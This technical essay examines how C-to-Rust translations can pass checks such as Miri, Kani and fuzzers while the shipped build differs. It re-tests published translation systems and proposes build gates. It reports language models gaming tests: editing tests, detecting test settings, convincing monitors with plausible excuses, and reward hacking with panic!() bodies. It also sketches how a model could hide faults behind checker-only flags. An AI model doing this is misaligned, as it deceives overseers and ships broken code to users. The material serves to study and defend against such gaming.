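| `cargo miri run --release` | On | Off | Off | Off |
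| `cargo build --release` | Off | Off | Off | Off |

`cargo miri run --release` comes closest to the shipped program, if the tester also selects the features that ship and Miri supports everything the program does. If the project releases with a custom profile, the tester can pass the profile's name with `--profile`. A library has no `main` function, so the tester can write a small program that calls the library's functions, in a separate package with the library as an ordinary dependency. If the library ships inside an application with its own profile settings, the tester has to copy those settings into the new package's `Cargo.toml`.

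The default run under Miri is still worth keeping because some of the standard library's checks detect misuse that is not yet undefined behaviour. *Macro assert_unsafe_precondition* distinguishes these from checks for immediate undefined behaviour, which Miri skips because it detects that behaviour itself. If a program breaks a documented library rule in one function and causes undefined behaviour much later, a run with debug assertions can stop at the original mistake. Under `--release`, Miri may report only the later undefined behaviour, or nothing if the test ends first.

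With `--release`, Miri would find the illegal read in the version of `copy_record` that uses `debug_assertions`. It would still miss the one in the original version, because `cargo miri` sets the `miri` flag in every profile.

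## Released translations that were not what the check accepted

In the examples so far, a flag or a build profile made one source compile into two different programs. The checked and shipped programs can also differ for simpler reasons. Researchers may publish the wrong file, or a check may pass without comparing the translation with anything. Both happened in the systems that Hassnain re-tested.

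### How the re-test worked

Hassnain chose the 34 systems in his survey from 69 candidates. Developers in only one of the 34 papers tested their check on translations they knew to be wrong. Eleven systems have releases that include both the original C and their Rust translations in a form other people can run, and Hassnain re-tested all eleven.

He built the C and Rust versions, ran both on inputs from fixed scripts, and compared every output he could observe, such as return values, printed text, exit codes and written files. When several differences had the same cause in the Rust source, he counted them as one defect.

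To count differences only where the C was well-defined, he ran it with sanitizers, compiler options that make a program report illegal memory accesses and other undefined operations. The C had to pass the sanitizers' checks under two compilers and give the same results at three optimization levels and with both signed and unsigned characters. He discarded 20 of the 180 candidate defects, mostly because the C's behavior was undefined or the input broke a documented precondition.

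The remaining 160 defects were in 126 translations, and all eleven systems had released some of these translations. Hassnain classes 93 of the defects as outright errors, meaning wrong outputs or crashes on ordinary inputs. Another 54 appear only on malformed or extreme inputs. The systems' own checks had accepted 86 of the defective translations, including 56 with an outright error. For 81 of these 86, the released check never compared the C and the Rust on an input that exposes the defect.

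Many of these acceptances are unrelated to differences between builds. A system called ACTOR accounts for 26 of the 86, and 14 of those differ from the C only in how they read numbers. For example, C's usual functions accept a number with a space in front of it, but Rust's `parse` rejects it. Better test inputs would have caught these differences. In other systems, the check either ran on a different file from the released one or barely examined the released one.

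### FLOURINE: the rejected draft in the release

*Towards Translating Real-World Code with LLMs* (Eniser, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes FLOURINE, a translator with a fuzzer that runs the original program and the Rust translation on the same inputs. A language model writes a candidate translation, and the fuzzer looks for an input on which the two programs give different results. If it finds none in five minutes, FLOURINE returns the candidate. Otherwise the model tries again, up to a limit of five rounds. The best way to retry was to ask for a new translation, which raised success rates by 7–21%. In these additional successes, the first candidate had failed and a later one had passed.

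Hassnain tested 286 files labelled as successes in FLOURINE's artifact (the published package of code and results), but FLOURINE's log lists 20 of them as rejected. The six files he found defective were all among these 20, and each was the first candidate in its experiment. The artifact does not contain the candidate that later passed the fuzzer.

One of the six packs four bytes into a 32-bit number. The C shifts the second byte left by 8 bits, the third by 16 and the fourth by 24, then combines them. The Rust does the shift and the conversion to 32 bits in the wrong order:

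```rust
let o2 = o2.wrapping_shl(8) as u32;      // the released Rust
let o2 = (o2 as u32).wrapping_shl(8);    // what the C does
```

On a single byte, `wrapping_shl` takes the shift distance modulo 8. Distances of 8, 16 and 24 all become 0, so the function adds the four bytes. For the bytes 24, 211, 56 and 46, it returns 337, while the C code returns 775,475,992.

The fuzzer rejected every defective file that Hassnain found. The published success rate may be right, because it counts the candidates that passed. But anyone who downloads the artifact gets code that failed the check. The other 14 rejected files may be harmless, since FLOURINE's fuzzer also counted disagreements on some inputs that Hassnain excluded, such as ranges whose minimum is larger than their maximum. But his inputs may have missed some defects.

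One of Hassnain's four recommendations is to release exactly what the check accepted. Comparing each released file with the accepted candidate would have been enough for FLOURINE, but conditional compilation can make the same file compile to different programs. A project could publish the file that Miri accepted for `copy_record`, and its users would still compile the raw copy. The recommendation therefore has to cover the compiled program as well as the source.

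### VERT: a proof that never reaches the comparison

In *VERT* (Yang, Takashima and colleagues, 2024), the released translation is the one that the check accepted, but the check checked almost nothing. The system produces two Rust versions of each program. Fixed rules generate the first by way of WebAssembly, a portable low-level format. This version is almost unreadable but serves as the reference. A language model writes the second, which is the translation people would use. A harness is supposed to give both versions the same input and assert that their outputs are equal. The tool bolero first runs the harness on random inputs for up to two minutes. The model checker Kani then tries to prove the assertion, up to a fixed number of loop iterations.

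Hassnain tested 305 of VERT's translated functions and found defects in 48. VERT's records show that all 48 passed bolero and 21 also passed Kani. However, the released Kani harness always runs the translation on the number 12. It then chooses either 0 or 1 as the input for the reference, so the two versions never receive the same number. In all 21 cases, Kani cannot reach the assertion that should compare them.

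One of the 21 calculates hexagonal numbers. The C returns *n*(2*n* − 1), but the Rust adds up a series whose sum is *n*²:

| *n* | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0 | 1 | 6 | 15 | 276 |
| Released Rust | 0 | 1 | 4 | 9 | 144 |

Even a working assertion would have missed the error if it had run both versions only on 0 and 1, but an input of 12 would have exposed it.

Kani passes such a harness because an assertion that no execution reaches can never fail. According to Kani's *Verification results*, Kani labels the assertion `UNREACHABLE` and reports it as holding vacuously. The sample summary on the same page shows 0 of 786 checks failed, with 41 unreachable, and ends with `VERIFICATION:- SUCCESSFUL`. A gate that checks only that last line accepts the translation.

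Developers can detect this with `kani::cover!()`, a macro that checks whether any execution reaches a given line or satisfies a given condition there. A blog post by Kani (2023) describes a less obvious mistake. A harness was meant to try every slice of a five-element array, but an off-by-one error kept the last element out of every slice, so verification succeeded even for an array whose last element broke the rule under test. A `cover` statement that checked whether a slice could span the whole array revealed the mistake.

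According to Kani's *Cover statement*, an unreachable or unsatisfiable `cover` check does not make verification fail by default, so the gate itself has to read the `cover` results and reject the translation in those cases.

VERT's other check had a similar weakness. The released bolero command only replays saved inputs, and just 2 of the 506 benchmarks come with any. Hassnain then spent 30 seconds fuzzing each of the 36 defective functions that take plain numbers. bolero reported a failure for 24, so real fuzzing would have rejected most of these functions, but only 6 of the failures were real differences on inputs where the C is well-defined.

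Yang and colleagues report that VERT raised the share of programs passing bounded model checking to 42%, from 1% with the same language model alone. VERT's artifact records 90 such passes for the functions in question, and according to Hassnain none of them reaches the assertion. The experiments behind the 42% may have used a different harness, but the released one gives no evidence that those 90 translations match the C code, though some of them may.

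### SACTOR: a failed test that exits with 0

SACTOR translates a C program piece by piece, links each piece of Rust into the original program, and runs the program's own tests. According to *LLM-Driven Multi-Step Translation from C to Rust Using Static Analysis* (Zhou, Lin and colleagues, 2025), these tests compare the C and Rust outputs, and a function counts as verified if every test passes.

In one released translation, of a card program called Holdem-Odds, a placeholder function returns true for every card. SACTOR's test notices the problem and prints a failure message, but then ends with exit code 0, which by convention means success. SACTOR's check reads only the exit code, so it accepts the translation. A test program can do this with very little code, as in this hypothetical example:

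```c
int main(void)
{
    if (!odds_are_correct())
        printf("FAILED\n");
    return 0;               /* reports success either way */
}
```

Either comparing the printed text with the C version's, as the paper describes, or returning 1 after a failed test would have caught the failure.

Hassnain found defects in 5 of the 34 SACTOR translations he could test, and SACTOR's check accepts all five. All except Holdem-Odds go wrong only on inputs that the tests don't include. The artifact leaves out the translations behind SACTOR's main published success rates, so nobody can use it to re-test those.

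### Checks on repaired output and stubbed calls

In three more systems, the check examined something other than what the user gets, or used tests that avoided the faulty function:

| Released translation | What the system's check examined | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|
| RustMap's `bzip2`, a compressor | The compressed file after a recovery tool had repaired it | A file that starts with 5,000 zero bytes, which the ordinary `bzip2 -d` command rejects |
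| C2SaferRust's `head`, which prints the start of a file | The exit status and error message, because the test sent the output to a device that refuses all data | Output that can lack the end of the file (4,095 bytes of the test's own file) |
| His2Trans's `buffer`, a text library | 14 tests that never call `buffer_append_n` | A function that appends all of "hello" when the caller asks for one byte |

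The released Rust translation of the `buffer` library fails a test that the library's original developers wrote for `buffer_append_n`. His2Trans had replaced the developers' tests with its own.

RustAssure comes closest to the mocks described earlier, because it compares the C and the Rust by symbolic execution but replaces every call through a function pointer with a stub. Its translation of a CSV library passes each field to a callback, which is called through such a pointer. With one option on, the C passes a null pointer for an unquoted empty field, so the callback can distinguish `a,,b` from `a,"",b`. The Rust cannot pass a null pointer there, so the callback receives the same input for both lines. RustAssure's artifact records no verdict on the function that passes the fields, but a check that replaces the callback with a stub couldn't have detected the fault.

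A check's record can also be wrong. C2SaferRust's log lists its rewrite of `tail` as passing. When Hassnain ran the same tests on the released version, it failed one because it prints the last 3 lines of a file when asked for the last 3 bytes.

### How often the build profile explains a defect

Hassnain built each system's Rust in the profile that the system uses. He then used the other profile to rebuild the translations behind all 30 crashes and 58 wrong outputs in integer code. The Rust still differed from the C in 86 of these 88 cases. The two defects that disappeared were overflow panics in translations by FLOURINE, which builds in release mode with overflow checks on.

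The same defect can be present under two build profiles but have different effects. Two of FLOURINE's functions need a mask for the lowest `len` bits of a number. The C calculates it as `(1 << len) - 1`, which is 7 when `len` is 3. The Rust shifts the wrong way, so `(1 >> 3) - 1` becomes `0 - 1`. The program panics if overflow checks are on, but otherwise the unsigned result wraps around to a number in which every bit is 1, and the mask keeps all the bits instead of the lowest three. The function then returns a wrong value unless the extra bits are 0.

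The 2% applies only to defects that Hassnain found in the first profile. He did not rebuild the other 72 defects or the translations that had agreed with the C. A function like `byte_at`, whose index check disappears in release builds, could therefore pass in the first profile, fail in the other, and never be counted. He tested His2Trans in both debug and release builds from the start, but for the other systems we can't tell from the study how many such functions there are. Still, the result makes it unlikely that profiles explain many of the errors he did find, most of which are mistranslations that behave wrongly in either build.

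### What the re-test could miss

Hassnain measured how well his tests work by planting small errors in the Rust, such as a changed comparison or a constant off by one, and counting how many the tests caught. The share ranged from 20% for C2SaferRust to 91% for PtrTrans, which had released only one translated project. Many of the errors missed for C2SaferRust were in code that his inputs never ran. The 160 defects are therefore probably an undercount, and translations without a known defect may still be wrong. Comparing defect counts between systems would also be misleading, because he tested some much more thoroughly than others.

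He used an AI assistant to group the differences into defects and to decide which ones to exclude. To check its work, he labelled 12 cases himself without seeing its labels. The two sets of labels matched on the cause of all 9 defects in the sample, but differed on whether to count 2 of the 12 cases. One of these was a real defect that the assistant had excluded. With a sample this small, the totals could be off by several defects in either direction. The main examples are more reliable, because anyone can run the released code on the inputs he gives.

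Hassnain does not report searching the translations for checker-only paths. His tests could have exposed one indirectly, but only with an input on which the shipped code behaves differently from the C, such as the malformed record for `copy_record`. The study therefore doesn't show how common such paths are in translated Rust.

These cases also provide no evidence that a model tried to game a check. In FLOURINE, the released files had failed the check, so the model gained nothing from them. In VERT and SACTOR, the faults were in the harness and the test program, and a correct translation would have passed just as easily.

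## Code-writing models that game or detect their tests

The defects Hassnain found have ordinary causes, but other experiments show that language models game tests, in some settings more than half the time. Most of this evidence comes from Python, where a model can change a test or write code that recognizes one, so applying it to configuration flags in translated Rust takes some inference.

### Tests that no correct program can pass

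When a program passes its tests, it is often hard to tell whether the model solved the task or cheated. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by making the tests contradict the task. It takes tasks from two existing benchmarks and alters their tests in two ways. A one-off change makes a single expected value wrong, so that a function whose correct answer is 2 has to return 3 to pass. A conflicting change keeps the correct test and adds a copy that expects a different answer. The instructions told the models to follow the written description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong, so any pass counts as cheating.

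For tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of repairs to real software projects, Zhong and colleagues ran each altered test against the project's real repair and against an empty one, and removed the test if either passed. This left 349 tasks for each kind of change. They took 103 tasks from LiveCodeBench, a collection of short algorithm problems.

They tested eight models, all from 2025 or earlier. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but on only 2.9% (3 of 103) of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. More capable models generally cheated more, although Anthropic's newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7.

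Editing the test was the simplest method and accounted for more than 79% of the cheating by the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods. When a test required one value to equal two different strings, GPT-5 wrote a class whose objects compare equal to any string.

Some programs detected the test while running. In one conflicting task, on the part of the Django web framework that starts a MySQL database client, Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote a function that checked for the exact database names and passwords in the test's settings. When they matched, the function counted its calls and returned a different database name on the second one. With any other settings, it behaved normally.

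How often the models cheated depended heavily on the setup. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, replacing a loose prompt with the strictest one reduced GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1%, but o3 still cheated on 33% of them. Letting the models submit several times with feedback on failed tests, as C-to-Rust repair loops do, raised the average rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 33% to 38%. Some models cheated less when they could flag a task for a human and stop. With this option, GPT-5's rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9%.

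These rates come from tasks that a model can pass only by cheating. A model translating C to Rust is rarely in that position, because a correct Rust version of a C function usually exists. But if the model can't find that version, it may face much the same choice between failing and cheating.

### A catalogue of exploits

*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) divides reward hacking in code into 54 categories and introduces TRACE, a benchmark of 517 coding sessions, 249 of them free of reward hacking. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the sessions on request and three software engineers reviewed them, so TRACE measures how well a model can detect reward hacking but not how often models do it.

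None of the definitions mentions code that depends on a build flag or detects that it is running in a test environment. The closest is "Input Recognition", which covers code that matches a test's exact inputs, like the MySQL example. Deshpande and colleagues drew on behaviour reported in earlier studies, so the gap suggests that those studies rarely mentioned build flags. It is weak evidence of how often models use them, because a researcher who runs only one build would be unlikely to notice.

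The detection results matter for anyone planning to use a model to review translations. GPT-5.2 did best, with an F1 score (which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms) of 45% when it saw one session at a time and 63% when it could compare several. Models often missed a hack if the user in the session had accepted the result or if the coding agent had been open about what it was doing.

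Zhong and colleagues had a similar problem when they used models as monitors. Their monitors caught 86–89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench but only 42–65% on SWE-bench. In one case, Claude Opus 4.1 contradicted the task by making Django prefer an outdated setting, which the altered test required. It explained the change as backward compatibility, and the monitor accepted the explanation. A comment such as "Miri does not support this operation" above a `cfg(miri)` branch could persuade a reviewer in the same way, and such comments are often true.

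### Rewards for C-to-Rust translation

The clearest example of reward hacking in C-to-Rust translation involves no flag. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dependency-Guided Repository-Level C-to-Rust Translation with Reinforcement Alignment*, trained a model with 7 billion parameters for a system called DepTrans. Its reward is

*R* = α · 1/(1 + *N*) + β · *A*,

where *N* is the number of compiler errors. *A* is the share of unit tests passed if the code can run, and otherwise a measure of how closely the text resembles a reference translation. With α = β = 1, a translation that compiles and passes every test earns 2.

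To see what each part contributes, Feng and colleagues also trained a version with β = 0, so that only compiling counted. On 145 test functions, 97.9% of its translations compiled and none was correct. The model had learned to write trivial code such as this:

```rust
pub fn copy_record(buf: &[u8]) -> Result<Vec<u8>, TooShort> {
    panic!()
}
```

The compiler accepts `panic!()` where a value of any type is expected, because `panic!()` never returns. A function body containing only `panic!()` therefore earns the same full reward for compiling as a correct translation, and is much easier to write. With both parts of the reward, 60.7% of the translations compiled and 43.5% were correct. Reinforcement learning can evidently make a translator much more likely to exploit whatever its reward doesn't check.

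Conditional compilation could also raise the compiler's part of this reward. Suppose a function contains three errors and earns 1/4. If the model puts the function under a flag that is off during scoring, and puts `panic!()` under the opposite predicate, the compiler never type-checks the faulty version and the score rises to 1. Users who build with the flag on would see the three errors.

TRAVEL, the system that Luo and colleagues trained with five tests per function, has a second reward for the quality of the model's reasoning. This reward does not come directly from running the program, but the model that assigns it was trained on scores based on the same kind of tests. In an earlier search, each translation counted as +1 if it passed all its tests and −1 otherwise, and the system averaged these results to score the reasoning that led to them. Reasoning behind a translation that passed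 only because of a flag would also have received a good score.

A system can also learn from its checks without changing a model's weights. *Translator vs. Challenger* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes TRAIL, which keeps written advice about translation and gives it to the model with later functions. One agent writes small C programs designed to expose gaps in the advice, and another translates them. If the translation fails, a third agent revises the advice, and TRAIL keeps the revision if the next attempt passes `cargo check` and `cargo test`. The advice also helped with projects other than those it came from, raising the share that passed their tests with GPT-5.4-mini from 55% to 70% on a second benchmark. Advice to put a difficult operation under a flag could spread to other projects in the same way if it made a test pass.

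The descriptions of these systems leave open which build earns the score:

| System | What the score depends on | What the description specifies about the build |
|---|---|---|
| TRAVEL | Compilation, five tests and a learned score for reasoning | Rust 1.81.0, but no build profile |
| DepTrans | Compiler errors, and unit tests or similarity to a reference | No build profile or flags |
| TRAIL | `cargo check` and `cargo test` | The two commands, but no profile or flags |

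By default, `cargo test` includes checks that a release build leaves out, and `cargo check` doesn't run the library. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the two commands don't establish full equivalence with the C code, and plan to add fuzzing and differential testing.

None of these scores includes a run under Miri or a fuzzer, so a model would gain nothing by using `cfg(miri)` or `cfg(fuzzing)`. Conditions on `test`, `debug_assertions` or Cargo features could affect the score. If a developer added Miri to the reward to make it stricter, conditions on `miri` could affect it too.

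### Why a flag could pay

There is no publicly known case of a language model putting translated Rust behind a checker's conditional-compilation flag to get past that checker. The risk is an inference from related behaviour. Models have written code that detects a test, and training has produced translations that score well but do nothing useful.

The inference rests on the fact that the reward depends on the checked build, while the value to users depends on the shipped build. If the two are the same program, any cheating that raises the model's reward is also in the program it ships. The MySQL code, for instance, still contains the test's passwords when users receive it. With a flag, the compiler leaves the checker's version out of the shipped program, so the cheating need not appear there.

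Detecting a checker also takes very little code in Rust. To recognize its test, the MySQL code had to compare four settings and count calls. In Rust, `#[cfg(miri)]` is enough, because Miri turns on the flag itself. The model doesn't need to see the tests, because the flag's name appears in Rust's public documentation. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, cheating fell almost to zero, but doing so would not hide the flag's name.

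Cheapness alone doesn't give a model a reason to use the flag. In `copy_record`, checking the length in every build takes less code than writing two versions, and both earn the full reward. The flag has an advantage only if the honest solution is hard to find, or if another part of the score favours the unchecked code. Speed is a likely example. Suppose a trainer awards 1 point for a clean run under Miri and up to 0.5 for the speed of the release build:

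| Version of the function | Miri | Speed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw access in every build | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Checked access in every build | 1 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| Checked under Miri, raw elsewhere | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The version with the flag wins because the trainer measures safety on one build and speed on another. The bytes library has two versions of `ptr_map` for a similar reason, but both return the same address.

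Training runs produce so much code that reinforcement learning can reward even a rare pattern, provided the model happens to write it. Luo and colleagues sample 8 translations of each function and go through the training data twice, which makes 240,000 translations for 15,000 functions, about the size of their training set. If one in 10,000 contained a checker-only path, the trainer would score about 24 of them and reinforce each one that did better than the average of its group.

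### Volkswagen's two calibrations

Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known example of a product that behaved differently under test. According to a notice of violation that the US Environmental Protection Agency sent the company on 18 September 2015, software in the engine's controller used the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure to detect when the car was undergoing an official emissions test. During a test, the software used settings that Volkswagen called the "dyno calibration", after the dynamometer, the rollers on which laboratories test cars. On the road, it used a "road calibration" that made the emission controls less effective, and emissions of nitrogen oxides rose to between 10 and 40 times the permitted level.

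The laboratory measurements were correct for the calibration that ran there, just as Miri's clean result is correct for the checked slice in `copy_record`. The discrepancy became known after researchers at West Virginia University measured emissions on the road. The equivalent test for a translation is to run the shipped build on an important input, such as the malformed record.

Two differences make the Rust case easier to investigate. Volkswagen shipped compiled software with both calibrations in every car, and the regulator had no readable version to compare with the test results. A gate for translated code has access to the source, where both paths are visible. Volkswagen's software also had to use sensor readings to determine that a test was under way, which is hard to explain as anything but test detection. A Rust program with `cfg(miri)` doesn't need to do this, because the person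 who runs Miri selects the code.

The American rules also allow a manufacturer to reduce emission controls in some conditions, for example when this is necessary to protect the engine from damage. But the manufacturer has to disclose and justify such devices when it applies for approval, and the EPA accused Volkswagen of failing to do so. A reviewer of translated Rust can likewise ask for a reason for each use of a checker's flag, and can reject an unexplained difference without deciding what anybody intended. In Volkswagen's case, other evidence settled the question of intent, including the company's admission that it had designed the software to detect emissions tests.

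### Imitation, convenience and gaming

A model may write `cfg(miri)` because it was trained on published Rust, which contains many such flags, usually for good reasons. It may also use a flag because the checker cannot run an operation or takes too long to run it. The model is not trying to get a faulty function accepted in either case, but the result can be just as dangerous if the shipped branch is wrong.

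Several observations would help to separate these explanations from gaming:

| Observation | Imitation | Convenience | Gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the flag appears | Often in the first draft | After an unsupported operation or a timeout | After the checker reports a real fault |
| What the shipped branch does | Usually the same as the checked one | Something the checker can't run | Keeps the reported fault |
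| If the gate drops that checker | The flag appears about as often | The flag becomes rarer | The flag becomes rarer |
| If the checker gains support for the operation | Little change | The flag becomes rarer | Little change |

The first row can mislead if the model has been through reinforcement learning. A model that earned high rewards with flags during training may put one in its first draft, before any checker has reported a fault, which would look like imitation. A researcher could test for this by having the model translate the same functions before and after training. If 1 translation in 1,000 contained a checker-only path before training and 1 in 20 did afterwards, published code could not explain the increase. Training again with the same tests but no flag set would show whether the reward for the checked build caused the increase.

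The model's own explanation is weaker evidence. An open statement that the flag is there to silence Miri would be informative, but a plausible reason, such as a limit of the tool, needs checking, as the story about backward compatibility shows. The reviewer can check it as they would a skipped test, by removing the flag and running Miri on the shipped branch.

A researcher could also measure the behaviour directly by adapting the method of *ImpossibleBench*. The C function that adds two bytes returns 4 for 250 and 10. The following test expects that answer in an ordinary build and a wrong one under Miri:

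```rust
#[test]
fn sum_wraps() {
    let expected = if cfg!(miri) { 5 } else { 4 };
    assert_eq!(add(250, 10), expected);
}
```

If the model can't change the test, a translation can pass both runs only by behaving differently under Miri. An honest model would return 4 in both and report that the test is wrong. This version suggests the flag to the model by showing it, so a fairer experiment would keep the two expected values in separate files and report only the failures. It should also include ordinary tasks that a correct translation can pass, because a developer couldn't infer from a high rate on impossible tests how often the model uses a flag when it could pass honestly.

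## Making every checker build the shipped configuration

A gate can remove the advantage of a checker-only path by building the program with the shipped settings for every checker. This is fairly easy for build profiles and Cargo features, which developers can choose freely. It is harder for flags that checkers set themselves, especially `miri`, because Miri's documentation lists no option for turning that flag off.

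### What the translator cannot edit

Suppose a team wants a gate for translations of the C file that contains `copy_record`. It can divide the project so that the translator supplies only the Rust source:

```
Cargo.toml             workspace and build profiles
Cargo.lock             exact version of every dependency
rust-toolchain.toml    compiler version
.cargo/config.toml     compiler flags and target
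records/Cargo.toml     features and dependencies of the library
records/src/           the translation
checks/Cargo.toml      requests records as an ordinary dependency
checks/tests/          tests with results recorded from the C
```

Before each run, the gate replaces every file outside `records/src` with its own version, which undoes any changes by the translator. The translator therefore cannot request a `portable` feature for tests or set `overflow-checks = false` under `[profile.test]`. If the translation needs another library, the team adds it to the package file. Because `checks` is a separate package, its tests run the library compiled with `test` off and with the features that ship.

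The gate also has to control environment variables, since some take priority over `Cargo.toml`. It can start each command with an empty environment and add only the variables on its list. `RUSTFLAGS` holds options for the compiler, `RUSTDOCFLAGS` for the examples in a library's documentation, and `MIRIFLAGS` for Miri. Several Miri options weaken the check. For example, `-Zmiri-disable-validation` stops Miri from checking that values are valid for their types, such as a `bool` being 0 or 1. Rust's documentation calls this option unsound because Miri can then miss bugs.

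Every command should also name the same target, the combination of processor and operating system the program is built for. Miri can interpret a program for a different system from the one it runs on, so a gate on a Linux server can check the Windows version, though Miri supports fewer operating-system functions for Windows targets than for Linux ones.

The compiler version is harder to keep the same. Miri comes only with nightly versions of Rust, the daily development builds, while most programs ship from a stable release. According to Rust's compiler source, a few flags, such as `relocation_model`, are on only in nightly builds. Code that tests these flags has to opt in to unstable features, so a stable compiler rejects it. A build script is more likely to make the builds differ, because it can check the compiler's version and turn on a flag of its own if the compiler is nightly. A team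 can avoid this by shipping from the same dated nightly version that runs Miri. Otherwise, it can pin both versions and compare what `rustc --print cfg` lists for each.

The fuzzer also needs `--no-cfg-fuzzing`, because cargo-fuzz turns on `fuzzing` by default. With that option, the fuzzer has to get past the same checks as in the shipped program, for example by using a harness that repairs checksums and signatures.

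### Recording every compiler call

The gate should also record what the compiler received, because fixed files don't prove that every build used the intended settings. With `-v`, Cargo prints each compiler call with its arguments. The gate has to start from an empty build directory, because Cargo skips crates it has already compiled. In one of Rust's tests of Cargo, a second `cargo check -v` on an unchanged project prints no compiler calls.

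The gate then compares the calls for each crate between the shipped build and each checked build. Suppose it had accepted the package file with the `portable` feature and run the library's unit tests. Shortened, the two calls would be:

```
shipped   rustc --crate-name records -C opt-level=3
checked   rustc --crate-name records -C opt-level=3 --test --cfg 'feature="portable"'
```

The gate keeps a list of allowed differences, such as output paths, the `--test` option for unit tests and the instrumentation that a fuzzer needs. `feature="portable"` is not on the list, so the gate rejects the translation without analyzing what the feature does. It should also reject a translation if a dependency has a difference that is not on the list.

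This log shows only the arguments that Cargo passes. A checker can add more afterward, as Miri does. To find these, the gate can add to each build a small crate that prints the values of `cfg!(miri)`, `cfg!(fuzzing)` and the other known flags.

### Searching the source for flags

A gate can also search the translation for flags, but the result depends on whether it searches the source before or after macro expansion. The compiler evaluates `cfg` predicates during this stage, when it replaces each macro call with the code the macro generates. Developers can print the expanded source. For `copy_record` with `miri` off, it contains only the `read_record` with the raw copy. The expanded source of the shipped build also omits any code that a flag adds just for the checker, like the earlier length check under `cfg(test)`.

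The unexpanded source contains both versions, but it hides any flag that a macro generates. For example, `debug_assert!` expands to a test of `debug_assertions`, so a search for that name would not find the assertion in `byte_at`. Mockall's `#[double]` hides `test` in the same way. Some macros also take predicates in their input, so a tool that looks only at attributes will miss a predicate inside a call to `cfg_if!`, a popular macro for choosing between versions of a piece of code.

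The best first step is to search the unexpanded source for every known flag name, including inside macro calls and in files that a `path` attribute loads. To find generated flags, the gate can expand the crate once with a flag on and once with it off, then look for differences. This is a simple form of comparing the compiled programs.

### The compiler's own checks on flags

A search for known names will miss a flag called `gate_server`. Rust's compiler can find it with the lint `unexpected_cfgs`, which produces the warnings about undeclared flags described earlier. The compiler receives the declarations through an option called `--check-cfg`. Cargo writes this option from the package file, and a build script can add more names. In this gate, the translator controls neither, so every undeclared name in the translation produces a warning. A line in the gate's package file turns the warning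 into an error:

```toml
[lints.rust]
unexpected_cfgs = "forbid"
```

With `forbid`, the translator can't silence the lint with an `allow` attribute in the source.

A second lint, `explicit_builtin_cfgs_in_flags`, checks the compiler's command line. According to Rust's *EXPLICIT_BUILTIN_CFGS_IN_FLAGS*, it reports an error by default when `--cfg` sets a flag that another compiler option controls. For instance, if a build script tries to turn on `debug_assertions` this way, compilation stops with a message that only `-C debug-assertions` should control this flag.

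The names that each lint covered in August 2026 leave several checkers' flags unprotected:

| Flag | Use in the source, under `unexpected_cfgs` | Setting it with `--cfg` |
|---|---|---|
| `miri` | Accepted | Accepted |
| `test` | Accepted if the build system declares it, as Cargo normally does | Accepted |
| `debug_assertions`, `overflow_checks`, `sanitize` | Accepted | Error |
| `unix`, `windows`, `target_os` and similar | Accepted | Error |
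| `feature = "name"` | Accepted if the package file declares the feature | Accepted |
| `fuzzing`, `kani`, `loom` | Warning unless declared | Accepted |
| Any other name | Warning unless declared | Accepted |

Neither lint warns about `miri`. The compiler deliberately accepts `test` on the command line because some projects replace Rust's test runner with their own and still set the flag. Clippy's `cfg_not_test` covers some uses of `test` in the source, but it doesn't cover any other checker's flag.

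Since Rust 1.85, the build system, rather than the compiler, has been responsible for declaring `test`. According to a comment in Rust's compiler source, a build system can forbid the flag by not declaring it, for example when a Cargo package sets `lib.test = false`. That would suit the layout above, where all the tests are in a separate package. The gate should check the recorded compiler calls to confirm that its version of Cargo omits the declaration.

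The first lint can also miss names, because Rust's documentation guarantees only that the compiler will check reachable predicates. If a module under `#[cfg(miri)]` contains a function under `#[cfg(gate_server)]`, the shipped build removes the whole module and may never report `gate_server`. The gate should therefore apply the lint in the checked builds too.

### How Miri turns on its flag

`cargo miri` uses a driver, a modified Rust compiler that interprets programs. The driver adds the options in Rust's *MIRI_DEFAULT_ARGS* to each call. In an older version of Rust's source, this list starts with `--cfg=miri`, followed by settings such as `-Zmir-opt-level=0`, which turns off MIR optimization. According to the August 2026 documentation, `miri` is still set for all interpreted code.

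The driver inserts these options at the beginning so that later arguments can override them. This works for the optimization level, which has a single value. But `--cfg` adds a name to a set, and the compiler has no option for removing it. A developer can't delete the flag from Cargo's command line either, because the driver adds it after Cargo has made the call. For the same reason, the log from `cargo miri test -v` doesn't show the flag.

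The gate can leave the flag on and change the code that tests it. Before running Miri, it copies the translation and replaces `miri` with `any()` in every predicate. An `any` with an empty list is false, so each predicate has the value it would have in the shipped build:

| In the translation | In the copy for Miri | Value on Linux |
|---|---|---|
| `miri` | `any()` | False |
| `not(miri)` | `not(any())` | True |
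| `all(unix, not(miri))` | `all(unix, not(any()))` | True |
| `any(miri, test)` | `any(any(), test)` | The value of `test` |

A tool that rewrites `cfg` predicates has to parse the code, because a plain text replacement would also change strings and function names. It must cover `#[cfg(...)]`, `cfg_attr` and `cfg!`. If it changes only the predicates and keeps the line breaks, Miri's error messages will still give the right line numbers.

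A macro from another library can generate `cfg(miri)` after the tool has finished, when the flag is still on. A more thorough solution is to modify Miri's driver to omit `--cfg=miri` for the translated crate and keep its other options. The compiler then evaluates every predicate in the crate, including generated ones, with the flag off. The gate can confirm this by adding a line to the crate that fails to compile if `miri` is on. However, the team then has to maintain its own version of Miri, whose source changes along with the compiler's.

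The team could instead turn on `miri` in the shipped build, which the compiler allows, so that users get the code Miri checked. This would remove the fault in `copy_record`. But dependencies would switch to their Miri versions too, so tokio would take a lock for each pointer it stores. Some code for Miri also calls functions that exist only inside the interpreter. According to a comment in an older version of Rust's driver, this is why the driver withholds the flag from procedural macros and build scripts, which run as ordinary programs.

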